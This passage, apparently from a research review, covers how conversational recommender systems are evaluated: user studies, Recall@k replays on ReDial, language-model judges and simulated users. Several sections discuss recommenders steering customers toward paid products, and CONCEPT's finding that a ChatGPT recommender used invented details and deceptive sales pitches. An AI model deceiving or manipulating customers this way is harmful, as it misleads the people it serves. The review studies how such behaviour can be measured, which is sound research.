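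Feng and colleagues also describe an experiment by Silva and colleagues (2024), in which 94 people read generic or personal explanations written by ChatGPT. Personal explanations seemed more effective when the recommendation was less relevant. They might have shown people a merit they would otherwise have missed, or made a poor match look better. Ratings collected before anyone has watched the film can't show which happened.

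An honest explanation does not always increase trust. In a 341-person study of fitness plans, also described by Feng and colleagues, participants trusted recommendations less when the explanation revealed that the system had used their friends' social media activity. An operator that judged explanations by how much they increased trust would have a reason to omit this information.

Length appears to matter less than content. Manzoor and colleagues estimated how strongly people's ratings of a reply's separate qualities predicted their overall rating. A one-point rise in the rating for adequate information went with a 0.37-point rise in the overall rating, compared with 0.36 for accurate recommendations and 0.07 for a good explanation. Appropriate length had a similarly small effect that was not statistically significant. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*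 (2026) found that giving one option a longer explanation than the other did not significantly change which one people chose, although the framing of the explanation did.

*On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which 97 participants preferred explanations written by a language model to simpler ones, partly for their background information. But the model's explanations were harder to follow when the reasoning behind a recommendation was complex.

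### Correcting the system

Sun and colleagues examined 417 conversations about films to find which habits went with satisfaction. People who described their tastes or named films they liked were more satisfied. Repeating the same request was among the most common patterns in conversations that people rated badly. One user could not get the chatbot to stop suggesting horror films, which he disliked "very much". Another reported that it had wrongly told him he disliked *The Matrix*, a mistake he could see and so could have corrected.

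In the study by Manzoor and colleagues, many of ChatGPT's failures occurred when the conversation had covered several films and the user asked something like "Is it good?" about the last one. ChatGPT often described a different film. Newer models should make this mistake less often, but a user who doesn't know the film may not notice the error.

Free text can make correction easier because people can object to things the system has no button for. In a film study by Martina and colleagues (2022), included in the review, the first suggestion was right 78% of the time when people could state only objective preferences and 88.5% of the time when they could add subjective ones. Their sense of control hardly changed, at 4.28 and 4.19 out of 5.

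In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants accepted the flawed paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the problem. Those who had answered questions asked for a change after 40% of recommendations, compared with 54% in the other group. Some of this drop is welcome, because fewer people needed to correct a wrong guess about their preferences.

### Liking a conversation and choosing well

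Zheng and colleagues could separate satisfaction from good judgement because they had planted the flaws themselves. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) instead made some of the conversations worse. At Google, they had 897 paid participants shop for clothes in 4,146 conversations, using an assistant that showed text and a row of products. In about a fifth of the conversations, the assistant was designed to misread keywords, dwell on trivia and search the catalogue with incomplete information.

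When the assistant was designed to be unhelpful, people's average satisfaction score fell from 0.38 to 0.23, and frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16. The rate at which they accepted a recommendation fell by 10.8%, which was not statistically significant, though a drop of that size would matter to a shop if it were real. Many people still accepted a recommendation from the unhelpful assistant, perhaps because their task was to find an item and accepting one completed it.

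The participants didn't have to pay for the clothes or wear them, and most user studies share this weakness. The typical participant in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues spent 17 minutes on all three decisions. Someone buying a lock for their own front door has more reason to check the delivery date. But they may also be more tired, more hurried or more attached to a brand, so it is hard to predict whether real shoppers would be more careful overall.

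Novelty is another problem for short studies. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which the appeal of natural language faded with repeated use, as people learned to use a graphical interface. The music diaries are among the review's few records of longer use. The 12 people who kept them valued the assistant's emotional support but were frustrated by its poor memory and generic replies.

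Scores from tests on recorded conversations, the usual alternative to asking people, may not reflect users' experience either. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, analysed real people's conversations with nine systems and found that users' satisfaction did not match the performance scores in earlier publications.

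## Tests on recorded conversations

The performance scores that failed to match users' satisfaction come from the oldest and easiest way of testing a conversational recommender. A researcher takes a stored conversation in which one person recommended films to another, and cuts it off just before one of the recommender's turns. The system reads everything up to the cut and produces a ranked list of films. Software checks whether the list contains the film the human recommender named. For the next test, the researcher moves the cut to the recommender's following turn, so the system reads the human recommender's earlier reply instead of its own. Because nobody has to talk to the system, a laboratory can run thousands of these tests in a few hours.

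### ReDial and INSPIRED

Most of these tests use ReDial, which Li, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs (*Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations*, 2018). They hired 956 workers in five English-speaking countries and paid each $0.50 per conversation. In each pair, one worker, the seeker, described their taste in films and asked for suggestions, and the other recommended films. The pair had to exchange about ten messages and mention at least four films. For every film, both workers recorded whether the recommender had suggested it, and whether the seeker had seen it and liked it. ReDial now has 11,348 conversations, including 1,342 for testing.

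In the original 10,006 conversations, 31,694 of the 51,699 mentions were of films the seeker had already seen. Even if seekers had seen every film they brought up themselves, they would still have seen more than two fifths of the films that recommenders suggested. The answer counted as correct in a test is therefore often a film the seeker already knew.

Hayati, Kang and colleagues (2020) built a smaller collection, *INSPIRED*, to study which ways of talking make a recommendation succeed. They hired 1,594 American workers for 1,001 conversations. Recommenders first read tips on strategies such as praising the seeker's taste or sharing a personal experience. The researchers encouraged them to keep talking until the seeker accepted a film. The seeker could then watch the trailer, and the recommendation counted as a success if they watched more than half of it and gave it four or five stars.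 Seekers rejected the film in only 12 conversations, perhaps because watching a trailer takes so little effort.

*HARPO* (2026), which presents a newer recommender, still uses INSPIRED. It has a language model sort the collection's sentences into 13 categories, including "persuade". Researchers who work with INSPIRED thus treat persuasion as an ordinary part of recommending.

### Recall@k

The usual score is Recall@k, the share of test cases in which the recorded film is among the system's top k suggestions. Suppose a system ranks the recorded film 1st, 4th, 8th, 30th and 60th in five test cases. Its Recall@1 is 1/5, or 0.2, because it ranked the film first in one case. Its Recall@10 is 3/5, or 0.6, and its Recall@50 is 4/5, or 0.8.

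Real scores are much lower. Kostric and Balog (2026) tested seven well-known systems under the same conditions in *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset*. The best Recall@1 was 0.049, which means the system put the recorded film first about once in twenty tries. The best Recall@50 was 0.507. Researchers often report Recall@50, although few people would want to hear fifty suggestions in a conversation. Bernard and Balog suspect this is because scores for short lists are too low to separate one system from another.

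### One right answer

Suppose the user in a recording asks for "something funny" and the human recommender replies with *Step Brothers*, a crude comedy for adults. One system lists ten famous comedies, with *Step Brothers* seventh, so it passes the test at k = 10. Another asks whether any children will be watching, which is a sensible reply to such a vague request but scores zero because it names no film.

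Some systems produce a ranked list at every turn, whatever text they write, so a researcher can score the list and ignore any question the system asks. Asking a question then doesn't lower the system's score, but it can't raise it either, because the user's next line in the recording responds to what was originally said, such as a suggestion of *Step Brothers*, and doesn't answer the question.

The test also counts nearly every other good comedy as wrong. Bernard and Balog found that more than 80% of ReDial's test cases have a single recorded film. To try to fix part of this problem, Kostric and Balog used the workers' records to give a system one point for a film the seeker had liked and half a point for a relevant one the seeker had already seen, then divided the total by the length of the conversation. By this measure, the system PECRS scored higher than UniCRS (0.053 to 0.041), although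 UniCRS had the higher Recall@1. However, a system can still earn points only for films mentioned in the original conversation.

### Repeated films

In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders* (He, Steck and colleagues, 2023), a program that only copied the films already mentioned in the conversation, starting with the latest, beat most of the trained systems. The program did well because people repeat a title when they discuss it. A recommender might suggest *Terminator* and name it again two turns later while talking about the plot, and the usual test counts the second mention as a new recommendation.

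Wang, Su and Chen (2022), in *BARCOR*, had already removed such repeats from their own data, but many later researchers left them in. Kostric and Balog measured the effect:

| System | Recall@1, all films | Recall@1, new films only | Recall@50, new films only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying earlier films | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| KBRD | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.300 |
| ECR | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0.337 |
| ReFICR | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.465 |

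Repeats occur in 12% of the test turns but account for about half of most systems' Recall@1. ReFICR, which runs on a much larger language model than the other systems, tied for first when repeats counted. Without repeats, it barely beat KBRD, which dates from 2019, but it was still the best at including the right film in a long list.

Differences this small are unreliable. When Kostric and Balog reran the seven systems with the original researchers' code, Recall@1 differed from the published figure by more than 10% for five of them. Scores also depend on the language model inside a system. Giving UniCRS a larger version of GPT-2 raised its Recall@1 on new films from 0.021 to 0.026, so a new method may look better only because its developers started from a newer model.

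### Pretended needs and memorised answers

Paid workers often have no film in mind. Asked about their preferences, one ReDial seeker replied, "Whatever Whatever I'm open to any suggestion." He et al. therefore collected 634,392 conversations from the discussion site Reddit, where people ask for recommendations because they want a film to watch. These requests are more detailed, but the conversations average fewer than three turns, so they test whether a system understands a request more than whether it can hold a conversation. *Rank-GRPO* (2025), a study of how to train language models to recommend, reports results on both Reddit data and ReDial.

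A language model may also have been trained on the test answers. ReDial has been public since 2018, and Kostric and Balog warn that even GPT-2 was released after it. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites a study of MovieLens-1M, a standard collection of film ratings, that found memorisation rates of 81% for GPT-4 and 13% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. These figures are for ratings rather than conversations, but they show how much of a public test collection a model can memorise. He and colleagues reduced the risk by testing on Reddit conversations from December 2022, after the stated end of GPT-4's training data, but newer models may have been trained on those conversations as well.

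### Scores for wording

Researchers have often graded a system's sentences separately from its choice of film. BLEU and ROUGE, two scores borrowed from translation and summarising, count the words and phrases a reply shares with the recorded one. If the human wrote, "You should watch *Step Brothers*, it's hilarious," a system that replied, "You should watch *Saw*, it's hilarious," would score well, although *Saw* is a gruesome horror film. The question about children would score close to zero. Another score, Distinct-n, measures how varied a system's phrases are. Bernard and Balog object that it ignores the conversation, so a varied reply may be irrelevant.

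### Comparing the scores with real users

In *CRS Arena*, Bernard, Joko and colleagues (2024) built a website where people chatted with two anonymous recommenders and chose the better one. They collected 474 conversations with nine systems, eight of which had published Recall@10 scores. For those eight, the correlation between the users' ranking and the ranking by recall was −0.24, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). With only eight systems, that is hard to distinguish from no relationship. One version of UniCRS had a Recall@10 of 0.513 on OpenDialKG, another collection of conversations, but satisfied only 5% of the people who used it. Slow replies caused some of the frustration, but users also complained of irrelevant and repetitive answers.

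Bernard and Balog based their 2025 critique on these conversations. They argue that a score should weigh what users gain against the effort they put in. Their most successful measure divides the number of recommendations a user accepts by the number of turns, so one accepted film in a ten-turn conversation gives 0.1. The ranking by this measure correlated with the ranking by satisfaction at 0.78, compared with 0.07 for Recall@1.

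The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because Bernard and Balog calculated it from the same live conversations that users had rated, while the recall scores came from replays. A useful question also lowers the new measure's score by making the conversation longer, and a system can raise its score by talking people into films they won't enjoy. Bernard and Balog propose replacing replays with interactive testing, using simulated users where real ones cost too much.

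### Language models as judges

A language model can also read a whole conversation and grade it. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via Large Language Models*, developed a method called CoRE, which gives a conversation a score from 0 to 4 on each of twelve factors:

- **Handling of the conversation:** coherence, recovery from mistakes, and proactiveness, which includes asking about preferences.
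- **Language:** grammar, naturalness and politeness.
- **Items:** fit to the user's interests, novelty and variety.
- **Content of the replies:** connection to the recommended items, explanations and factual accuracy.

Four copies of GPT-4o-mini then play an ordinary user, a film expert, a linguist and an interface design expert. Each receives the scores for three of the factors and rates from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to use the system. The four read each other's reasons and can revise their ratings for up to four rounds. The final score is the average of the four ratings.

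Unlike Recall@k, this method gives credit for a good question. CoRE's scores also had a correlation of 0.70 with the overall scores that human raters gave to 80 conversations, compared with 0.14 for Recall@1. Most of the benefit came from the twelve factors, because simply averaging GPT-4o-mini's scores for them gave a correlation of 0.66. The debate more than tripled the amount of text the models had to process.

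The human raters read conversations between a system and a simulated user rather than using the systems themselves. Each conversation had only one human rater, so the study can't show how often people would have agreed with each other.

The judges have several known weaknesses:

- They let one quality colour another. GPT-4o-mini's scores for coherence and proactiveness had a correlation of 0.84, and Llama-3-8B ranked the four systems in the study in the same order on practically every factor.
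- They are poor at judging variety and novelty. On variety, the best model's agreement with people was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- They check facts from memory. Chen and colleagues found few errors, but the films were old and well known, and they expect more trouble with recent or obscure ones.
- They may favour their own kind. GPT-4o-mini played the simulated user, ran the system that came first, supplied the scores for the debate and played all four debaters.

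CoRE's instructions to the judge add two problems. On fit to the user's interests, a system scores four out of four if its list contains the recorded film but at most three if it offers only similar films, so the scoring still favours a single right answer, though less strictly. On explanations, the judge must consider how well the system persuades the user to accept the recommendation, so a good sales pitch could earn a high mark.

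### What replays are good for, and why they miss steering

Recorded conversations are still useful for checking whether a change to a system has made its search worse, since every version is tested on the same requests. Recall over longer lists is steadier than Recall@1. In Kostric and Balog's reruns, Recall@50 stayed within 5% of the published figure for all seven systems.

Researchers can also edit recorded conversations and measure how the edits affect a model's recommendations. He and colleagues removed the film titles from conversations and found that the accuracy of the GPT models fell by less than 10% on average. When they kept only the titles, the language models' accuracy fell by more than 60%. The models evidently rely much more on what people say they want than on which films they mention. They also measured the bias towards famous films. *The Shawshank Redemption* made up about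 5% of GPT-4's suggestions on ReDial, while the human recommenders' most frequent choice made up about 2% of theirs.

Scores on recorded conversations can't show whether an agent is steering users. Suppose a studio pays an agent's operator to promote *Step Brothers*. If the agent names the film for that reason, it gets full marks because the human recommender also named it. If the studio pays for another comedy instead, the agent scores zero, but so would an honest agent that chose a different film. A replay also can't show whether the agent changed anyone's mind, because the user's lines are already fixed.

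A language model that judges the conversation faces a similar problem. It could give the outdoor shop's praise of pack B high marks on most of CoRE's factors, because the conversation doesn't show what the shop earns on each pack or that the agent left out a better one.

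## Tests with simulated users

Simulated users, the programs that play the customer in a test, let researchers try out whole conversations without recruiting anyone.

Suppose a researcher wants to test the headphone shop's agent. She writes a profile of a customer who flies often, wears glasses and won't spend more than $150, and hides it from the agent. A rule-based program or a language model uses the profile and the conversation so far to generate the customer's next line. The conversation usually ends when the customer accepts a product or after a fixed number of turns. The researcher calculates a score, such as the share of conversations that end with a suitable pair of headphones.

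Many researchers give the simulated user a single target product instead of a profile. The user rejects every other product and gives hints until the agent finds the target. This makes scoring easy, but few real shoppers have one exact product in mind and withhold its name.

### Simulated users that follow rules

In *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, Zhang and Balog (2020) say that if real users do better with one system than with another, simulated users should too. The two groups' scores don't have to match.

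Each simulated user worked through a list of actions, such as stating a wish, asking for similar films or ending the conversation. If the chatbot responded suitably, the simulated user moved on to the next action. If not, it tried another way of getting the same thing. Its sentences came from handwritten templates, a few with deliberate typing errors. Its tastes came from a real person in the MovieLens film ratings, using eight films that the person had rated. When a chatbot asked whether it had liked one of these films, the simplest version answered yes or no at random, with equal odds. The most elaborate version used the real ratings and averaged them by genre, so a simulated user whose ratings for several horror films were low always said it disliked horror.

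Zhang and Balog compared simulated users with paid human users on three film chatbots, called A, B and C. They used two scores. The reward was up to 20 points for what the chatbot could do, minus one point for every turn the user needed. The success rate was the share of turns in which the chatbot responded appropriately.

| Users | Reward: A | Reward: B | Reward: C | Success: A | Success: B | Success: C |
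|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 8.88 | 7.56 | 6.04 | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.727 |
| Simplest simulation | 8.04 | 7.41 | 6.30 | 0.774 | 0.836 | 0.718 |
| Most elaborate simulation | 11.12 | 10.65 | 9.31 | 0.870 | 0.847 | 0.784 |

Both simulations ranked the chatbots correctly by reward, but the elaborate one put A and B in the wrong order on success rate. It also left as soon as it found a film it would like, after about six turns with chatbot A, while people took nine and often kept exploring. Yet outside judges found it the most convincing. Shown a real and a simulated conversation side by side, they mistook the simulated user for the human 36% of the time and couldn't decide 23% of the time. A simulated user can therefore seem more human without predicting any better how people will fare with a system.

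This is weak evidence that simulation works in general. Three chatbots can be ranked in only six ways, so a correct ranking is not very surprising. The programs were also modeled on 75 real conversations with the same three chatbots, and a developer with a new system would first have to collect similar conversations with it.

### How iEvaLM changed the ranking

Language models made the handwritten templates unnecessary. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation*, used language models to simulate users because ChatGPT had done surprisingly badly in replays. In 36 of the 100 failures they examined, ChatGPT had asked a clarifying question, which earns no credit in a replay.

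The iEvaLM method starts from a recorded conversation and has a language model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in 2022, continue it as the user. The model's instructions include the target, the film recorded as the right answer. The model must accept that film, refuse all others and describe the target without giving its title. The conversation ends when the system recommends the target or after five rounds.

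Wang and colleagues also ran a more restricted version, in which the system could only recommend films or ask about the genre, actor or director. A template then supplied the true answer for the target film. These are the Recall@10 scores on ReDial:

| System | Replay | Restricted questions | Free conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.169 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| BARCOR | 0.170 | 0.201 | 0.190 |
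| UniCRS | 0.215 | 0.238 | 0.317 |
| ChatGPT | 0.174 | 0.536 | 0.440 |

ChatGPT, helped by a separate model that matched its replies to films, went from well behind UniCRS to well ahead of it. Some of the improvement reflects how much the simulated user revealed, since anyone who knows a film's genre, star and director has a good chance of naming it.

To check the method, Wang and colleagues had five people play the user in 100 conversations. The four systems ranked in the same order as with simulated users, and ChatGPT scored 0.56 with people and 0.46 with the simulation. But the people had the same instructions as the language model and also knew the target, so the check shows only that a language model can play this part roughly as a person would, not that customers with wishes of their own behave this way.

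### Giving away the answer

A more serious problem was that the simulated user often revealed the film it was supposed to hide. *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (Zhu, Huang and Sang, 2024) found that the title was sometimes already in the recorded opening of the conversation, and that at other times the language model named it despite its instructions. If the target is *Step Brothers* and the simulated user says it wanted something more like *Step Brothers*, the system only has to repeat the title to succeed.

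The researchers ran iEvaLM again and discarded every success that followed a leak. They used ReDial and the film conversations in OpenDialKG:

| System | ReDial, Recall@10 | With leaks removed | OpenDialKG, Recall@1 | With leaks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.229 | 0.143 | 0.269 | 0.086 |
| BARCOR | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.273 | 0.198 |
| UniCRS | 0.454 | 0.245 | 0.280 | 0.167 |
| ChatGPT | 0.539 | 0.271 | 0.425 | 0.127 |

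ChatGPT's score on ReDial fell by half, and its lead over UniCRS shrank from 0.085 to 0.026. Its Recall@1 on ReDial fell by 80%, from 0.220 to 0.044. Zhu and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was still the best of the four systems, which is true for the longer lists, but on OpenDialKG it dropped from first to third when only the top suggestion counted.

The correction is probably too harsh, because it discards some conversations that would have succeeded without the leak but keeps those in which a system failed. A fairer test is to withhold the title from the simulated user. Zhu and colleagues did this with SimpleUserSim, which knows only the target's features until the system recommends it. With this user, and with the remaining leaks removed, ChatGPT had a Recall@10 of 0.458 on ReDial, compared with 0.223 for UniCRS. It still ranked third on OpenDialKG when only the top suggestion counted.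 ChatGPT's advantage on ReDial therefore seems real, but it doesn't hold for every dataset and list length.

The test may also not have been very interactive. A very large share of the successes came in the first round, before the simulated user had written anything, and the systems rarely asked about preferences. Much of the score therefore measured how well a system interpreted the recorded opening, which a replay also measures.

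*CONCEPT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) avoids both the hidden title and the single right answer by giving its simulated user a set of preferred features instead of a particular film. Any film with those features counts as a success. Each user has one of 12 personalities, such as optimistic or bored, and the language model considers the user's state of mind before it replies. *RecUserSim* (2025) is a later attempt to make simulated users more realistic and varied.

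### How simulated users differ from people

Hiding the target from a simulated user doesn't make it behave like a person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation*, Yoon, He and colleagues (2024) compared three OpenAI models with real film-goers on five tasks: choosing films to talk about, saying whether they liked a film, giving an opinion of it, asking for a recommendation and judging one.

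The models kept mentioning the same famous films. The researchers measured variety with entropy, which is higher when mentions are spread over more films. People's requests on Reddit scored 11.73, equivalent to mentions spread evenly over about 3,400 films. GPT-4 scored 4.78, equivalent to about 27 films, when it was given only a personal title and surname to play. Telling it a film that a real person had mentioned raised its score to 9.50.

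The simulated users were also too easy to please. For 200 well-known films, the researchers asked 100 simulated viewers whether they had liked each one and compared the answers with real ratings. The correlation was only 0.24 for GPT-4. It couldn't be calculated for text-davinci-003, the model that played the user in iEvaLM, because all its simulated viewers liked every film. When the researchers told GPT-4 how picky each viewer was, the correlation rose to 0.75, so a simple instruction can correct much of the problem.

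The simulated users' requests were harder to fix. People wrote short but specific requests, such as "Rock climbing movies" and "Movies about alcoholism", while GPT-4 wrote vague ones, such as "Got recs?" A recommender may do well on vague requests without being tested on unusual ones. The models could also take a request too literally. When GPT-3.5 played someone who wanted a film with a loner as the main character, it rejected *Nightcrawler* because it isn't "about" a loner.

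These models are old, but simulated users are still too agreeable. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that simulated users tend to accept most film suggestions, whatever their stated tastes, while real users reject nearly half.

The largest comparison of simulated users with real people concerns customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people deal with an AI agent that normally serves simulated customers, using 165 tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. They then compared 31 simulated users with these people, using an index that averages six scores out of 100. Four scores cover behaviour: style, how much information the user gives at once, requests for clarification and reactions to the agent's mistakes. The other two cover how often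 the agent succeeds and how the user rates it afterwards.

The index was 92.7 when the researchers compared people with other people, and 76.0 for the best simulated user, played by DeepSeek-V3.1. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to adjust without complaint, whereas a person would have objected. This made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded more often than it did with people. The simulated customers also gave overly generous ratings afterwards, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

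More capable models won't necessarily solve this. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 on the index, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the best of four models specially trained to imitate people scored 67.2. Greater general ability reliably went with more faithful imitation only among OpenAI's GPT models. The human benchmark also has a weakness, because the participants were themselves playing customers from written instructions and had no real need for the service.

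### Forty shoppers and their simulated twins

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* goes further and tests whether a language model can imitate a particular person. Forty participants each did two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for a total of 80 sessions. Half looked for a monitor and a wedding outfit, and the other half looked for an office chair and a hiking jacket. Each task had a budget, and participants put their choice in the cart without buying it.

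Before the tasks, participants spent about 15 minutes answering questions about their income, shopping habits, personality and daily routine. The researchers turned each person's answers into a description and gave it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which acted as that person's "digital twin". The twin did the same tasks on the real Amazon site by clicking and typing, and filled in the same questionnaire. The researchers also included in the description priorities they had inferred from how the person shopped during the study, so some resemblance between the twin and the person was built in.

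| Measure | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus per session | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Words in the first message | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Recommended products clicked | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Related questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Choices that duplicated another choice in the group | 23% | 45% |
| Satisfaction with the chosen product (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The twins matched people best in the broad outline of a session. They sent about as many messages as people did and, like them, tended to open with the type of product and the budget. The study also reports a score of 0.9 out of 1 for agreement on whether to buy, but this is very weak evidence of a match because every participant chose something, so a program that always bought would have got a perfect score.

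The agreement ended once the shopping began. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a person's sequence of actions and their twin's was 0.11. The twins looked at more options, while people settled quickly on what mattered to them. Twin and person chose the same product in only one session in 80 (1.3%). Exact matches are unlikely when Amazon sells so many monitors, and the study didn't test how often a person would make the same choice twice. But the twins were also too much alike. Although they were based on descriptions of 40 different people, they duplicated each other's choices about twice as often as people did.

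The questionnaire results looked more encouraging, as people and twins gave similar average ratings for helpfulness, coherence, enjoyment and trust. However, similar averages don't show that each twin's ratings agreed with those of the person it simulated, and 40 people are too few to rule out moderate differences. Twins also reported significantly lower satisfaction with the products they had chosen than people did. The paper is inconsistent about which group rated Rufus more favourably relative to ordinary search.

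Written comments differed more clearly between the people and the twins. One man complained that Rufus had shown him women's clothes for the wedding, and others missed being able to see many products at once. The twins rarely complained, and mostly praised Rufus for being efficient and well organised.

### Which comparisons simulation supports

Simulated users that give too much away can change how systems rank, because they tend to favour systems that are good at picking up hints. Removing the leaks in iEvaLM reduced Recall@10 on ReDial by about half for ChatGPT and UniCRS but by less than 2% for BARCOR, probably because BARCOR was bad at using what the simulated user told it.

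Simulation is most reliable for comparing versions of one system, when the change is unlikely to affect how the system exploits the simulated user's habits. A developer could check whether a new search tool finds suitable headphones more often for the same 1,000 profiles. Large differences are more reliable than small ones. To rank quite different systems, developers also need to test at least some of them with real users. Absolute scores from simulation poorly predict what customers will do.

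Some faults can be found without assuming anything about how people behave. *CONCEPT* reworded users' messages without changing their meaning and gave both versions to a recommender built on ChatGPT. It recommended the same items only 52% of the time. When the recommendations differed, only 12–17% of the items fitted the user's preferences, so the recommender wasn't just offering equally good alternatives. Real people would find it tedious to have the same conversation twice in slightly different words.

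Researchers can also test the simulated user before relying on it. Meshi and colleagues built their deliberately unhelpful clothes-shopping assistant partly for this purpose. Real people were less satisfied with it than with the normal assistant, so a simulated user that reported equal satisfaction with both would fail the test, however natural its sentences sounded. The researchers worry that developers will otherwise improve their systems for simulated customers without benefiting real ones.

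### Why simulated users say little about persuasion

An experiment on persuasion has to measure how much a sales pitch changes a customer's choice, but the design of a simulated user can determine the result in advance. The simulated user in iEvaLM must refuse everything except its target, so no pitch can persuade it to take another film. A simulated user that accepts nearly everything is also a poor test, because it would have accepted most products without a pitch.

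iEvaLM does include a score for persuasiveness, from 0 to 2, which a language model awards to the system's explanation of its last recommendation. But the instructions give full marks to any explanation that mentions the target film. For other films, the judge compares them with the target on the basis of the explanation. ChatGPT's score of 1.33 on ReDial, the highest of the four, therefore partly reflects how often it found the right film.

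*CONCEPT* uses simulated users who can accept a film that doesn't suit them. They accepted a recommendation from the ChatGPT recommender in 71% of conversations on ReDial and 64% on OpenDialKG, compared with less than 2% for each of three older systems. On OpenDialKG, 75% of the items they accepted did not match their preferences. Huang and colleagues count every such mismatch as a deceptive tactic by the recommender, and report that its explanations often contained invented details.

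Invented details are a fault, but the 75% can't be read as a measure of deception, because an agreeable simulated user would also accept unsuitable films from an honest recommender that had chosen badly. The same doubt applies to the finding that the recommender used deceptive sales pitches on optimistic users and honest explanations on pessimistic ones. A language model told to be optimistic may simply accept more unsuitable films, which the measure would record as more deception.

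The result can also depend on which model plays the customer. In one test, Yoon and colleagues had models choose between a film that a person had suggested in answer to a request and a film suggested for a different request. Without explanations, text-davinci-003 preferred the relevant suggestion 81% of the time. When both suggestions came with explanations, this fell to 66%, perhaps because the explanation made the wrong film sound attractive. GPT-4's rate hardly changed, from 91% to 90%. Depending on the model they used, researchers might conclude that explanations can mislead customers or that they are harmless, but neither result shows how people would react.

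Suspicion is especially hard to simulate. When asked about future use in the Rufus study, some people warned of manipulation, while the twins mostly expected to rely on the assistant more. A test with such twins could miss customers who would notice a sales pitch and resist it, as well as those who would give in because they are tired or don't want to seem rude.

This problem affects training as well as measurement. An agent trained to get simulated customers to accept its recommendations could learn whatever wording works best on the language model simulating them. That wording might or might not work on people, and the simulated customers' reactions can't show which.

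Researchers can still use a simulated customer to find out what an agent will say. Suppose the outdoor shop's agent tells a simulated hiker that pack B is the lightest of the three. The researcher can check the catalogue and see that the claim is false, whether or not a real hiker would have believed it. She also knows what the simulated hiker wanted, so she can calculate how much worse B is for him than A, which is rarely possible with a real customer.

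## Formal models of questions, payment and steering

A formal model of shopping needs a rule that turns a customer's wishes and a product's features into a number, which economists call utility. Researchers can then calculate how much worse one product is than another for a given customer, what a question is worth to that customer, and what a seller might pay to have the agent ask it.

### What a question is worth

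Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, uses an example small enough to work through by hand. A customer can spend up to $160 on headphones, and the shop has two pairs, each scored out of 10 for comfort, battery life and a third feature that can be taken as noise cancelling.

| | Noise cancelling | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet pair | 9 | 4 | 6 | $103 |
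| Comfortable pair | 4 | 10 | 6 | $114 |

Each customer gives each feature a weight, and the three weights add up to 1. The utility of a pair is then:

(weight × score ÷ 10, added up over the three features) − (extra cost over the cheaper pair ÷ 400)

The comfortable pair costs $11 more, so it loses 0.0275.

The agent doesn't know the weights, but it has a belief about them, which is a probability for each possible combination. Suppose it starts by treating every combination as equally likely, so that each feature has an average weight of one third. Because utility is a weighted sum, the agent can calculate each pair's expected utility from these averages. The comfortable pair scores 0.639 and the quiet pair 0.633, so an agent that asked no questions would recommend the comfortable pair.

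Now suppose the agent asks whether noise cancelling or comfort matters more. If the customer says noise cancelling, the average weights become 1/2 for noise cancelling, 1/6 for comfort and 1/3 for battery life, and the quiet pair wins, 0.717 to 0.539. If she says comfort, the comfortable pair wins, 0.739 to 0.550. The agent assigns equal probability to the two answers, so the expected value of its recommendation is 0.728.

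The value of a question is the expected utility of the best choice after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best choice without it. Here it is 0.728 − 0.639 = 0.089. The agent should ask the question when this value outweighs the trouble of answering. A question that can't change the recommendation has no value, even if the agent would learn a lot about the customer from the answer.

Some systems, such as the one in *A Bayesian Approach to Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2020), instead ask the question that should leave the least uncertainty about which item is right. The two rules can select different questions, because telling two nearly identical pairs apart removes a lot of uncertainty but hardly improves the choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives a language model an explicit belief, a list of possible preference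 profiles with their probabilities, and has it propose a single clarifying question.

### A few questions or a longer list

An agent that is unsure what a customer wants can ask her questions, or show her several products and let her choose. Cao and Hu (2026) compare the two approaches in *A Solicit-Then-Suggest Model of Agentic Purchasing*. In their model, the customer's ideal product is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each way preferences can vary. The agent starts with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief about where the point lies, asks m rounds of questions and then shows k products. The loss measures how far the customer's choice falls short of her ideal.

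Their main result is that questions and products can substitute for each other but reduce the loss at very different rates. With m questions, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. With k products shown, it shrinks only in proportion to k^(−2/d), where d is the number of dimensions. Halving the loss therefore takes about twice as many questions or about 2^(d/2) times as many products, which is twice as many products in two dimensions, 32 times as many in ten and 1,024 times as many in twenty. The number of products grows this quickly because a list has to cover the combinations of features that the customer might want, and these multiply with every dimension.

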